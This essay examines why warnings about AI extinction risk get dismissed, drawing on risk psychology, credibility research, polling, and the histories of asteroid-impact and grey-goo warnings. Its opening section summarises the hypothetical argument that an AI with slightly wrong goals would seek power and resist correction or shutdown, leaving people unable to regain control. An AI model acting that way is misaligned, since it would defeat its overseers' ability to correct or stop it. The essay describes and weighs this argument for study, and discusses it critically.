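# Why warnings about AI risk are taken for fiction or clickbait: credibility, viral spread and the identity of those who warn

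## How people judge a danger nobody has seen

AI risk warnings are claims that advanced artificial intelligence could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Academic writers usually class these outcomes as existential risks, meaning dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. An early version of the idea dates from 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote that the first machine to outdo people at every intellectual task would be the last invention they need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Most later warnings expand on that condition.

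The usual argument for AI risk starts with the companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can do nearly all the mental work people do. Several companies are attempting this, and some aim beyond it. Engineers train such a system and then test how it behaves, rather than writing its goals line by line, and nobody has a reliable method for making sure that it pursues what they wanted. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to turn the system off, so a system with slightly wrong goals would have reasons to gain power and resist correction. If it were also better than people at planning, persuasion and engineering, people might never get control back. The argument doesn't require the system to be malicious or conscious, and critics dispute every step of it.

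Reactions to warnings about AI have varied far more than the argument behind them. When a reporter raised the danger at a White House briefing in the spring of 2023, people in the room laughed, on camera. *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, a page by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the most advanced AI development, cites the laughter as a reason why others hesitate to bring the subject up. That November, the British government gathered ministers and officials from more than two dozen countries at Bletchley Park to discuss, among other things, the same danger. Famous scientists had issued statements between the two events, but no new proof had appeared.

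A person who hears the warning judges whether it sounds possible, whether the speaker is credible, and what other people will think of them for taking it seriously, often within seconds and without noticing. These judgments can conflict. A senator may find the claim possible and the scientist honest, and still keep quiet because colleagues would smirk. The speaker's record provides some evidence about whether the warning is true, while the expected reaction of colleagues provides almost none.

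### Does it sound possible?

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* (2007) examines why people call a forecast "absurd". Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who has spent most of his career warning about advanced AI, had an obvious interest in the question. He proposed that people compare a claim with what they know and find it less believable the less it resembles anything familiar. This heuristic, or rule of thumb, works nearly all the time. It leads people to reject claims that eggs can unscramble themselves or that water flows uphill, but it can also lead them to reject the idea that machines could think. He also suspected that people react more strongly when an odd claim comes with a plan or a request. They may shrug at a stranger who reports a little blue man in the street, but they will be less patient if the stranger asks for their wallet and promises that the little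 blue man will bring a pot of gold in return. AI risk warnings nearly always come with a request, whether for money, for regulation or for a halt to a profitable industry.

Yudkowsky thought the rule fails in three circumstances. A listener may know the underlying law and ignore it, like someone who can calculate that a helium balloon will rise but won't believe it until it does. A listener may have good abstract evidence, such as a statistical study, but give more weight to how odd the conclusion sounds. Or appearances in a subject may change so fast that familiarity is a poor guide. He put fifty-year forecasts in this last group. He cites a 1913 fraud accusation against the radio pioneer Lee de Forest, whose accusers called it absurd, and a deception of investors, to say that the human voice would cross the Atlantic before many years had passed.

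Yudkowsky concluded from such cases that over the last few centuries people who cried "absurd" did worse than if they had said "I don't know". That is too strong, as readers commented under the essay, because he had picked forecasts that sounded mad and came true. Those that sounded mad and proved wrong don't get into the history books. But one commenter made a better version of the argument, which holds even if most absurd-sounding claims are false. Suppose ten claims sound absurd and one comes true. One listener gave each claim a 1 per cent chance, and a second gave each 10 per cent. On the nine failures the first listener did slightly better, by a factor of 0.99/0.90 each time, or about 2.4 in all, but on the one success the first listener did ten times worse. Overall the first listener did about four times worse, despite being right about nine of the ten claims. So a claim's oddness is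 some evidence against it, but not enough by itself to justify putting its chances at one in a thousand.

Nobody has time to look into every strange claim. In *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander illustrates this difficulty with a man who rejects evolution because he finds it too obvious that monkeys can't turn into humans to think about it further. To him, this dismissal presumably feels no different from a justified one. Alexander dislikes the easy solution of relying on argument with other people to tell the two apart, but most listeners without technical training may have no alternative.

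In 1973, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described another shortcut, the availability heuristic, in which people judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In one experiment, they asked whether certain letters, including K and R, appear more often in first or third place in English words. Most people chose first place, although the letters tested are more common in third. It is much easier to think of words by their first letter.

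Nobody can recall an example of human extinction, because it has never happened and would leave no survivors. People can recall, as PauseAI concedes, a long run of prophets who wrongly announced the end of the world. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that internet searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the release of ChatGPT, the open letters and the Bletchley Park meeting. They rose in late August 2025, when the press reported on the suicide of a teenager, Adam Raine, and his use of a chatbot. The timing suggests that the public responds more when there is a case to remember, though search data cannot prove what moved people.

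Trippenbach and colleagues doubt that films about machines taking over can make up for the lack of real images of the danger. They contrast these films with *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that they say did affect opinion and policy. Their explanation is that viewers in 1983 remembered the photographs of Hiroshima, and many had lived through bombing themselves, while a film about killer robots reminds viewers of other films about killer robots. This is a reasonable conjecture, not a finding.

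A different line of research starts from how dangers feel. In 1987 the psychologist Paul Slovic summed up a decade of it in the journal *Science*. The psychometric paradigm, as researchers call the method, has people rate dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear reactors, on scales such as how new each is and how far a person can control the exposure. The researcher then looks for scales that rise and fall together. Two dimensions accounted for much of the pattern:

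- Dread takes in lack of control, catastrophic potential, fatal consequences and an unfair division of risks and benefits.
- Unfamiliarity, which Slovic labelled "unknown risk", takes in hazards that people cannot observe, that are new to them and to science, and whose harm comes late.

Lay people's judgments of risk were most closely tied to dread, and the more they dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted the state to regulate it. Experts' ratings tracked expected deaths per year much more closely. Two of the lay groups ranked nuclear power the riskiest of thirty activities and technologies, while the experts ranked it twentieth.

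On Slovic's map of risks, an uncontrollable machine intelligence should rank as more dreaded and less familiar than nuclear reactors, and people should be demanding rules for it. For years few did. A likely reason is that his subjects rated things they already knew to be real, such as reactors. People seem to need to believe a danger is real before they dread it, and those who consider it fantasy can even enjoy it, as cinema audiences do. If this is right, someone could go from laughing at the warning to wanting the technology banned without passing through mild concern.

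### Is the speaker credible?

Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss published the classic experiment on source credibility in 1951. They gave Yale students an opinion questionnaire, had them read articles on four topics some days later, and questioned them again immediately afterwards and four weeks later. The articles covered the sale of antihistamines without prescription, the blame for a steel shortage, the effect of television on cinemas, and whether anyone could yet build a nuclear-powered submarine. Hovland and Weiss attributed the same article to different sources for different students. Some thought the submarine article came from J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime laboratory that built the atomic bomb, and others thought it came from *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper.

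Averaged over the topics, a net 23 per cent of readers moved towards the article's position when it was attributed to a trustworthy source, and about 7 per cent when it was attributed to an untrustworthy one. The gap was widest for the submarine, the only topic that was about whether a machine nobody had yet built was possible. Both groups learned the contents equally well, so distrust had not stopped people from paying attention. After four weeks the difference had largely disappeared, apparently because readers remembered the argument but no longer connected it with its source. Psychologists call this the sleeper effect, a term Hovland and two other colleagues introduced in 1949.

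Source credibility depends on perceived expertise and perceived honesty, and people who warn about AI have trouble being seen as both expert and honest. An employee of an AI company knows the systems but owns shares whose price depends on people believing those systems are powerful, while a campaigner owns no shares but has usually never trained a model. PauseAI lists several ways people explain scientists' warnings, including that the scientists are paid by big technology companies, belong to a cult or a conspiracy, or want attention. These explanations all concern the scientists' motives rather than their expertise. Group loyalty also affects credibility, because people tend to believe experts who share their values, a habit researchers call cultural cognition.

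PauseAI says such suspicions are comforting because doubting the messenger is easier than facing the message. That may be true of some people, but it would explain disbelief just as well if there were no danger, and it is sensible to be wary of people who sell a product. Testimony about one's own motives is better evidence. The same page quotes Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, who came late to the worry and gains nothing by explaining why. He thinks he had not wanted to think too much about it because it is hard on a scientist's ego to accept that decades of work might be dangerous.

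Scientists also decide among themselves who counts as a scientist, and in 1983 the sociologist Thomas Gieryn called this boundary work. He defined it as attributing certain qualities to the methods, people and values of science in order to exclude some other activity. One of his examples was the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who told the public that science was useful and rested on experiment when he was arguing against the churches, but that it was theoretical and sought knowledge for its own sake when he was arguing against engineers. Both descriptions were honest, but each time he chose the features of science that his rivals lacked.

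In the debate on AI, people do boundary work with the labels "science fiction" and "religion", and each camp calls members of the other "not a real expert". Boundary work isn't shameful in itself, and astronomers do it when they keep astrologers out of their journals. But these labels are only verdicts, so a listener who wants to know whether they are right has to find out what reasons, if any, came with them.

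### What will other people think of me?

In 1968 Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire in a small room. According to a textbook hosted by CNM, a community college in New Mexico, the experimenters let white smoke in through a vent after a few minutes and watched through a one-way mirror. Of the students who sat alone, 75 per cent went out to report the smoke, compared with 10 per cent of those who sat with two actors who ignored it. When three real subjects shared the room, someone reported the smoke in only three of the eight groups, or 38 per cent. If each of the three had behaved like a student alone, at least one person would have reported it in about 98 per cent of groups (1 − 0.25³).

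The result may arise because people dislike looking frightened over nothing, or because they read the calm faces around them as a sign that nothing is wrong. Grace (2021) notes that Latané and Darley leaned towards the second explanation, and that students who stayed put said afterwards that they had not thought the smoke came from a fire. An early post by Yudkowsky, *Bystander Apathy*, also mentions diffusion of responsibility, where everyone hopes someone else will act first, but this fits emergencies that threaten a stranger better than those that threaten the bystanders themselves.

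Yudkowsky returned to the experiment in 2017, in an essay arguing that there is no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence. Most fire alarms are false, he observed, and smoke under a door is far better evidence of fire. An alarm is useful because everybody hears it and knows that everybody else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish walking out. For AGI he expected only smoke, meaning results that would alarm some researchers but that others could always explain away until AGI arrived. He believed that people mistake their fear of embarrassment for doubt about the danger. To tell the two apart, he suggested imagining that you give AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving within some number of years, and then that everyone else gives it the same chance and agrees on what to do about it. If the second case feels very different, the hesitation comes from fear of embarrassment rather than from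 the probability.

Yudkowsky also described a conference panel where well-known AI researchers had been agreeing that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive feat that they were confident no system would manage within two years. After a silence, they gave two tentative answers, one of which was a robot that could put away the dishes without breaking any. Yudkowsky took the silence to mean that their earlier confidence had been partly for show. They could equally have been silent because the question was hard and they had no notice of it.

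His forecast has held up in one respect. At various times, people proposed chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as signs that AGI would be close. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, an online explainer, notes that machines have since met these tests without general agreement that AGI was close. But this history is also consistent with the tests having been poor indicators from the start.

Grace, who studies the future of AI at the research group AI Impacts, accepts the argument about embarrassment but rejects the one about alarms. She points out that real fire alarms often fail to make people leave. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was also ringing. Ten people died in a fire at a Woolworths store in 1979, all of them in the restaurant, where diners had reportedly been reluctant to leave their meals or their unpaid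 bills, though Grace is unsure how well supported that explanation is. She thinks people act less on a danger when others are watching, so concern rises more slowly than it should. It still rises, because a few people speak early, put up with the embarrassment and make it easier for others to follow. Worry about the ozone layer, for example, grew without any single agreed moment of alarm. The slow international response to COVID-19 is harder to explain this way.

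The experiment used only eight groups of students, and it probably tells us less about a years-long public argument than its fame suggests. Research on bystanders grew out of newspaper stories that neighbours watched the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964 and did nothing, which CNM's textbook acknowledges were false. Skeptoid, a podcast about popular misconceptions, quotes a study of video recordings of real public conflicts in which at least one bystander stepped in about 90 per cent of the time, and more often when more people were present. A street fight is easy to recognise, though, while the smoke in the experiment was ambiguous, as the evidence about AI is. But the students were under time pressure and had little to go on except one another's faces, whereas people who hear about AI can read, argue and change their minds over years. The experiment doesn't show that the public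 is paralysed, but it does give a reason not to treat silence among colleagues as proof that they are unworried.

PauseAI quotes the computer scientist Jeff Clune as saying it was once "almost dangerous from a career perspective to admit you were worried". This is one man's recollection on a campaign group's page, but it is directly about AI researchers and doesn't rely on an analogy.

### How a warning grows or fades as it spreads

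So far the listener has been a single person. In 1988 Roger Kasperson, Slovic and several colleagues described what happens when many people pass news of a danger to one another, which they called the social amplification of risk.

1. Something happens, or someone reports that it might: an accident, a leak, a laboratory finding.
2. Scientists, reporters, agencies, campaigners and friends relay the news. Each selects some parts, drops others, and adds a judgement or an image.
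3. Those who receive it interpret it with their own shortcuts and loyalties, and look especially for signs of worse to come.
4. They respond. They protest, sue, stop buying, demand a law, or shrug.
5. The responses have effects of their own on prices, regulation and the reputation of whole industries. These reach people far from the original event and can start the process again.

Heavy coverage, open disputes between experts and dramatic presentation all tend to make a danger seem larger to the public. The way information about a danger is passed on can also make it seem smaller, an effect called attenuation. The 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island killed nobody outright but did lasting damage to the nuclear industry, while familiar dangers such as smoking drew less alarm than their death tolls warranted.

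Hugo Neri and Fabio Cozman applied this framework to AI in *The role of experts in the public perception of risk* (2020), using Twitter data from 2007 to 2018. They found that the image of AI as a risk was mostly one of existential risk, that it became popular after the last quarter of 2014, and that experts' public statements had driven it rather than any actual disaster. Twitter users don't represent the whole public, but the finding matters for credibility. The first step in a chemical scare is a spill, while for AI it was people talking. A spill leaves evidence even if people distrust whoever reported it, but when there has been no accident, they can judge a warning only by its argument and its speaker.

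Nobody can say that society has amplified a danger without first having some idea of how large it is, and this weakness in the framework is especially serious for AI. Engineers can at least count deaths from dams or pesticides, but there is no such count for extinction. Researchers can trace how the warning spread and who altered it on the way. But studying the public can't show whether people ended up too afraid or not afraid enough, because that depends on how dangerous AI is.

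### Concern and salience

A warning can reach nearly everyone, and worry most of them, without becoming a political issue. Pollsters measure concern by asking people whether something worries them, and salience by asking how important they consider it relative to other problems. Trippenbach and colleagues, most of whom work for advocacy organisations, compare the two. In various polls, around 60 per cent of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. Yet in surveys of about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025, respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. The same person can easily give both answers. People can tell a pollster they are worried without giving anything up, and without colleagues hearing. These figures predate the polls of 2026.

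The paper also reports a test of messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. The researchers wrote eighteen short messages on six themes, showed each person four at a time over fifteen rounds, and asked which were the most and least compelling for actions such as signing a petition. Messages about jobs ranked first, and those about children also did well. Messages about existential risk ranked last overall but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

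The paper attributes this to an aversion to reminders of death, a poor grasp of exponential growth, and the difficulty of caring about things unconnected to one's own life. The claim about death rests on terror management theory, and Many Labs 4, a replication project across many laboratories, failed to find one of that theory's standard effects. The message test cannot separate the three explanations. It also forces a ranking, so a message about extinction could move a great many people and still finish last if the others moved slightly more. The test measured which messages people found compelling, not how many people thought the one about extinction was true.

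## Asteroids and nanomachines: two earlier warnings that sounded like fiction

In the 1980s a few astronomers began to warn that an asteroid could end civilisation, and the American engineer Eric Drexler warned that microscopic machines might one day consume all life on Earth. Both warnings sounded like fiction, and neither asteroids nor nanomachines had ever destroyed a town. Governments now pay astronomers to track asteroids, and in 2022 NASA changed the orbit of one to practise deflecting a dangerous one. Hardly anyone works on runaway nanomachines, and Drexler has withdrawn much of what he first said about them.

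### Counting craters

The idea of a deadly impact is much older than good evidence for it. According to Clark Chapman's *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (1998), the Harvard astronomer Fletcher Watson wrote in 1941 about the danger of an asteroid a few miles wide. Chapman, a planetary scientist, took part in much of what he describes. In the late 1960s a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) worked out how to stop an asteroid on a collision course, but nothing came of it. Novelists took more interest. Arthur C. Clarke's *Rendezvous with Rama* (1973) opens with an impact that destroys northern Italy, after which the survivors set up a warning system called Spaceguard. In *The risk of raining stones*, Clarke could not recall what had drawn his attention to the subject.

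Some of the best evidence came from rocks that Apollo astronauts brought back from the Moon. Laboratories could date the rocks, and by counting the craters on surfaces of known age, geologists could estimate how often large objects hit the Moon and the Earth. In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his geologist son Walter and two colleagues reported in *Science* that a thin layer of clay at Gubbio in Italy was unusually rich in iridium, a metal that is rare in the Earth's crust but common in meteorites. The clay dated from the time when the dinosaurs died out, and the team concluded that an asteroid about six miles wide had killed them. Many palaeontologists disliked such a haphazard explanation, but in 1991 other geologists identified a crater of the right age at Chicxulub in Mexico.

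An impact that large happens perhaps once in 100 million years, but a much smaller one could still wreck civilisation. In 1994 the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro put the threshold for a global catastrophe at a diameter of about 1.5 kilometres. They wrote that an object that size would end agriculture and probably kill more than a billion people. Chapman's history gives the interval between such impacts as a few hundred thousand years. If it is 400,000 years, someone who lives to 75 has about a 1 in 5,300 chance of one happening in their lifetime, and if a fifth of humanity dies, about a 1 in 27,000 chance of dying in it. This calculation is crude, but the result is close to published estimates. The Planetary Society's *Sizing Up the Threat from Near-Earth Objects (NEOs)* lists the risk as 1 in 40,000, between floods and tornadoes.

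The average is odd because asteroids kill nobody in nearly every century and a billion people in a single one. Spiked's *Rocking our world?* (2002) accepted that the risk was real but compared it with that of an air crash, which few people spend long worrying about. It also argued that new science could not explain why asteroids had suddenly become frightening.

### The giggle factor

Good numbers did not make the subject respectable. Astronomers complained of "the giggle factor", which the Los Angeles Times' *Sometimes the Sky Does Fall* explains as the tendency to snicker at asteroid warnings. Don Yeomans, who ran NASA's programme on near-Earth objects, remembered people laughing and asking, "Yeah, when was the last time?" The Dish's *From Amnesia To Armageddon* (2013) quotes him as saying that people took the threat less seriously simply because nobody saw the objects. This is an example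 of the availability heuristic. The answer to their question was 1908, when an object exploded over Siberia and flattened a forest, but hardly anyone who laughed would have known that.

Scientists were nearly as wary as the public. In 1988 Chapman and David Morrison, a NASA astronomer, submitted a paper on the present-day danger of impacts to a conference about mass extinctions. The organisers rejected it, partly because they feared it would distort discussion of the dinosaurs, but after an appeal they let the two men present a poster, though not give a talk. *Science* later rejected their main article without review, for reasons they never learned, and *Nature* published it in 1994. When Vice President Dan Quayle, whom comedians already mocked, expressed concern about impacts in a speech, columnists made fun of him, which could discourage other politicians from raising the subject. He reportedly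 lost his temper with the aide who had arranged the speech.

Some setbacks had causes other than ridicule. In 1981 NASA held a workshop on the asteroid hazard in Snowmass, Colorado, and the participants drafted a 90-page report that was never published. Some people suspected that NASA had buried it because it discussed using nuclear bombs in space. Chapman interviewed those involved and concluded that the chairman, the geologist Eugene Shoemaker, had taken on too much work and never finished the report.

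### Spaceguard and the bomb designers

In 1990, after lobbying by aerospace engineers, a committee of Congress told NASA to run a study on finding asteroids and another on stopping them. Morrison led the first. Its report, *The Spaceguard Survey* (1992), called for a comprehensive search as the first step in any defence. NASA credited Clarke's novel for the name. The plan called for six telescopes, which would cost $50 million to build and about $10 million a year to run. In 25 years they would find 90 per cent of the Earth-crossing asteroids wider than a kilometre.

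The search would very probably find that none of the asteroids was on course to hit Earth. That finding would be useful because an asteroid's path can be predicted decades ahead, so most of the risk came from not knowing which asteroids existed. The committee estimated that such a result would leave only a quarter of the original risk, mainly from comets arriving from the outer solar system for the first time.

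The study on stopping asteroids went badly. Its participants met in January 1992 at Los Alamos, the laboratory that had built the first atomic bombs, and Morrison (2003) gives a first-hand account. The dominant figure was Edward Teller, a creator of the hydrogen bomb and a champion of the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American programme to shoot down missiles from space. His protégé Lowell Wood had written that objects as small as four metres across reach the ground about once a year and kill hundreds of people a year on average. Morrison and Shoemaker explained that such objects break up harmlessly in the atmosphere. Nobody disputed this, but one weapons scientist after another then presented schemes for shooting down four-metre objects at the last moment. A missile is about that size, and some of the astronomers wondered whether this was a coincidence. Teller suggested that it might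 be appropriate to develop a bomb a million times more powerful than any yet built.

The organisers had made reporters more suspicious by keeping them out. Afterwards the *Wall Street Journal* ran the headline "Never mind the peace dividend, the killer asteroids are coming!" NASA printed few copies of either report and issued no press releases. It had offered $1.5 million for searches, but less than $500,000 remained by the time it awarded the grants.

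Felicity Mellor, who studies science communication at Imperial College London, drew on these meetings for a broader criticism in *Colliding Worlds* (2007). She argued that the astronomers had turned asteroids from objects of study into a threat by telling stories structured like science fiction, in which technology saves the Earth at the last moment. Such stories need a weapon at the end, so in her view they drew the astronomers towards the weapons scientists and helped make weapons in space look legitimate, even though many of the astronomers disliked the idea.

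Much of the history fits Mellor's argument. The astronomers took their survey's name from a novel, the Shoemakers advised the makers of the film *Deep Impact*, and Pete Worden, an Air Force colonel who had worked on missile defence, helped to pay for some of the searches. But "allied" oversimplifies the relationship. Chapman had his name taken off the Los Alamos report. At a meeting in Sicily in 1993, according to Morrison, nearly everyone except Teller wanted to put off testing any way to deflect asteroids, and the argument lasted until the final minutes. Sagan feared that anyone able to push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. The crater counts also do not depend on how astronomers told the story. Mellor's argument is about which remedies came to seem natural and who stood to gain from them, so her argument and the impact rates could both be correct.

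### Jupiter, false alarms and Chelyabinsk

In early 1993 only a quarter of Americans had heard of the impact hazard, according to a poll by Paul Slovic, whose work on dread is discussed above. That spring the Shoemakers and David Levy discovered a comet orbiting Jupiter that had already broken into pieces. The pieces hit the planet in July 1994 and left black spots the size of the Earth, which amateur astronomers could see from their gardens. Benford wrote in *The Big Wham* that the impacts had resonated strongly with the public. Chapman thinks the subject might have languished without the impacts.

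After the comet, budgets changed more slowly than opinion. Congress asked for a new search plan before the last fragment had fallen, and Shoemaker's committee produced one that would cost about $60 million over ten years. NASA passed it on in August 1995 but recommended against funding it. By early 1998 the agency had adopted a goal of finding 90 per cent of the dangerous asteroids wider than a kilometre within a decade, but had added very little money.

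A mistake helped to change this. On 11 March 1998 the astronomer Brian Marsden announced that 1997 XF11, an asteroid about a mile wide, might pass within 30,000 miles of the Earth in 2028. Time quoted him as saying that a collision was unlikely but "not entirely out of the question." The story led the news around the world. The next day other astronomers, using older photographs and better calculations, found that the asteroid would miss. Chapman describes the press as somewhat disenchanted with astronomers, and one reporter pursued an unfounded theory that Marsden had been trying to stir up interest in a film. But the scare also brought the subject back to Congress. In May members of both parties criticised NASA's inattention, and the agency promised to pursue the goal and roughly double its spending. The National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) reports that NASA had nearly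 reached the goal by 2009.

Astronomers also looked for a calmer way to announce possible impacts. At a meeting in Turin in 1999, they adopted the Torino scale, devised by Richard Binzel of MIT, which combines the chance of an impact with its energy in a single number from 0 to 10. The scale shows reporters how much attention an object deserves, but they can still ignore it. In 2003 the British press announced that an object called 2003 QQ47 might end the world in 2014. Spiked's *Near Earth, but far out* (2003) pointed out that astronomers had only posted a request for more observations, and blamed a government information centre for the headlines. A few years later, according to The Space Review's *Asteroid turns hot potato*, the public had grown so used to predictions of doom that another alert caused little fuss.

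In February 2013 an object about 20 metres wide exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk. Nobody had detected it beforehand, and the blast shattered windows across the region and injured some 1,500 people. In *Planetary Defense*, Green credits the event with an unprecedented rise in political will. It was also somewhat embarrassing for both sides at Los Alamos, because the object was much bigger than the ones Wood wanted to shoot down but far smaller than the ones the astronomers had said to look for.

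NASA tested a defence against asteroids in September 2022 by flying its DART (Double Asteroid Redirection Test) spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one. The impact shortened Dimorphos's orbit by about half an hour. IET's *Averting Armageddon* remarks that when a film about blowing up an asteroid came out in 1998, few people would have believed that a real test would follow a couple of decades later.

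The next scare, over asteroid 2024 YR4, followed a different course from XF11. Astronomers discovered it in December 2024 and at first gave it a 1.3 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, according to *Enabling planetary defense* (Kendal, Kujawa and Lubin, 2026). In February 2025 the figure rose past 3 per cent, and within days it fell almost to zero. Estimates for harmless asteroids often rise and then collapse like this, though to many readers it must have looked like dithering. Suppose early observations narrow an asteroid's future position to a strip 100 times as wide as the Earth, with the Earth somewhere in it. The chance of a hit is then about 1 per cent. If better observations shrink the strip to 30 Earth-widths and the Earth is still inside, the chance rises to about 3 per cent. Another round of observations usually leaves the Earth outside the strip, and the chance falls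 almost to zero. NASA published each step, yet Swinburne University of Technology still began its press release about the asteroid, *From asteroid mining to space rustling*, by granting that a collision "might seem farfetched".

### Grey goo

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), a mostly hopeful book, Drexler proposed building things from the atoms up with "assemblers", machines far too small to see that would hold reactive molecules in place and bond them in a chosen order. A single assembler could never make anything large enough to be useful, so he suggested that assemblers first make more assemblers. If each took 1,000 seconds to copy itself, ten hours would allow 36 doublings, turning one machine into more than 68 billion. In less than two days, Drexler wrote, the assemblers would outweigh the Earth, if they hadn't run out of raw material long before.

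Later in the book he warned that artificial "bacteria", tougher than real ones and able to feed on almost anything, might blow about like pollen and reduce the living world to dust within days. He said people in the field called this the grey goo problem, and he used it to argue for sealed laboratories and careful design.

The idea reached a much larger audience in April 2000, when *Wired* published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* by Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems. Joy warned that nanomachines, engineered diseases and intelligent robots could all copy themselves, and thought people should give up some lines of research. In Michael Crichton's thriller *Prey*, published two years later, a swarm of nanomachines escapes from a plant in the Nevada desert and learns to hunt. In 2003 British newspapers reported that Prince Charles was afraid of grey goo, though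 he later said he had never used the expression.

Meanwhile the word "nanotechnology" had come to cover much ordinary chemistry and materials science. President Clinton announced a national programme in 2000, and in December 2003 Congress authorised $3.7 billion over four years. Most of the work was on particles, coatings and better measurement, but The New Atlantis (2004) claims that legislators discussing the field's industrial potential had Drexler's molecular manufacturing in mind rather than products such as stain-free trousers. The field's promoters did little to correct them. Sparrow (2007), in *Revolutionary and Familiar, Inevitable and Precarious*, argues that enthusiasts called nanotechnology a revolution, which attracted money, while also presenting it as nothing very new, which reassured people who asked about risks. Grey goo made it hard to keep these two descriptions separate,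 because the goo would come from the same assemblers that made the technology's promise exciting.

### Drexler against Smalley

Among chemists, Richard Smalley of Rice University did the most to separate them. He had shared a Nobel Prize in 1996 for discovering a new form of carbon. In a 2001 *Scientific American* article, he made two objections to assemblers. The first was that a machine that controlled every atom in a chemical reaction would need many tiny fingers, and there would be no room for them all because the fingers would also be made of atoms. The second was that the atoms would stick to the fingers and not come off.

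Drexler answered in an exchange of letters that *Chemical & Engineering News* printed on 1 December 2003. He wrote that he had never proposed such fingers, and that every living cell contains a working counterexample, the ribosome, a molecular machine that builds proteins to order from amino acids. Smalley replied that ribosomes need water, and that living things, which do their chemistry in water, cannot make steel or silicon chips. He asked which chemistry Drexler intended to use. Drexler said his machines would work dry, bringing reactive molecules together mechanically, as a factory would. Smalley retorted that Drexler had left real chemistry for a world in which atoms go wherever a programmer sends them. Smalley had just read school essays by pupils who worried about self-replicating robots, and he finished by accusing Drexler and his circle of scaring children.

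Some readers think Drexler won this exchange, and others think Smalley did. In *Bounding an emerging technology*, Kaplan and Radin (2011) examine how it came to look like a contest with two sides. They argue that both men were doing boundary work, using the magazine to shape what would count as nanotechnology and who could speak for it. Smalley's last letter is an obvious example, since it put Drexler outside chemistry altogether. Drexler invoked the physicist Richard Feynman, who had talked about building with atoms in 1959, and this made the chemists look like latecomers to Drexler's own subject.

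Kaplan and Radin's more original argument is that the magazine helped shape the debate. They call such publications "para-scientific" because they are closely tied to scholarly journals but also court readers from other fields. Their editors want an argument people will follow. By setting the letters out as point and counterpoint, Kaplan and Radin argue, the magazine's staff recruited Drexler and Smalley as much as the two men used the magazine, and turned a tangle of uncertainties into two irreconcilable positions. The result attracted readers and influenced policy and research. It left little room for other views, such as that molecular machines were feasible only in water, or feasible but a century away. A reader who wanted to know how likely assemblers were would have found them presented as either certain or impossible.

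### Where the critics were right

None of this shows that Drexler was right. Forty years after his book, nobody has built an assembler or shown how to get from existing chemistry to one. *The New Atlantis* wrote that no critic had been able to sustain a scientific case against Drexler since he set out his ideas rigorously in the early 1990s. That may be a fair complaint about Smalley, whose objection about fingers applied to a design that Drexler disowned. But a proposal can survive its critics for years without being close to working, and the person who proposes a machine has to show that it can exist. A 2006 National Research Council review similarly found that nobody could reliably predict what such systems would achieve, and it recommended experiments.

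The case for grey goo was weaker still, because an assembler might work without any danger of goo. A runaway replicator would need to find energy and every necessary element in soil or seawater, carry its own instructions, resist damage, and out-compete microbes that have been evolving for billions of years. The doubling sum doesn't show that this is possible. A common gut bacterium can divide every 20 minutes, nearly as fast as Drexler's imaginary machine, and at that rate the descendants of one cell would also outweigh the Earth in under two days, but they run out of food first. In 2000 Robert Freitas, who was sympathetic to Drexler's programme, calculated that goo spreading quickly would give off enough waste heat to be detected, and that a version slow enough to stay hard to detect would need many months to spread.

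The British government had asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology as a whole, and they reported in July 2004. They saw no evidence that anyone would build self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future. But they thought loose nanoparticles, which factories were already making, might be toxic in ways that larger pieces of the same substances were not, and they advised against releasing them into the environment until more was known. Their dismissal of self-replicating machines was better than Smalley's because they gave reasons and directed attention to a risk that researchers could test in a laboratory.

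Drexler himself had already softened his warning. In *Safe exponential manufacturing* (2004), he and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing did not need machines that move about and copy themselves. A desktop factory with its parts fixed in place, fed with prepared chemicals, would be simpler and more efficient, and it could not replicate out of control. Making grey goo would take a long, difficult and deliberate effort with no commercial purpose. Drexler told interviewers that he wished he had never used the term. He no longer warned of an accident, but he still believed in assemblers and feared that someone might use them as weapons.

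### Why the astronomers did better

The dates only partly support the popular explanation for why people accepted the warning about asteroids and not the one about nanomachines, which is that they had seen a comet hit Jupiter but had never seen any grey goo. NASA turned down a search a year after the impacts, and the promises of substantial funding came in 1998, after the false alarm and shortly before two hit films. The impacts were also weak evidence about the risk to the Earth, since Jupiter is hit at least a thousand times more often. But they made such an event imaginable, which seems to have helped people accept numbers that had been available for years.

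Those numbers were the best reason to believe the astronomers. Shoemaker published his impact rates in 1983, and anyone who doubted them could recount the craters. Drexler's calculation showed how fast a replicator would multiply if it existed and never ran out of raw materials, but not how likely anyone was to build one. Still, measured rates alone did not persuade officials, who ignored Shoemaker's for a decade.

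The cost of a first step also mattered. In the mid-1990s NASA was spending less than $2 million a year on searches, and experts thought that raising this to about $4 million might be enough to meet its goal in 20 years. Telescopes would find interesting objects even if none was dangerous, so a sceptic could support the survey without quite believing the warning. Joy wanted scientists to abandon whole fields, but nanotechnology also had a cheap first step, which was to study whether assemblers were possible. An early version of the bill that became the 2003 act called for a study of molecular manufacturing, while the final act referred to "molecular self-assembly", which usually means molecules arranging themselves without any assembler. Drexler's supporters blamed industry lobbying for the change.

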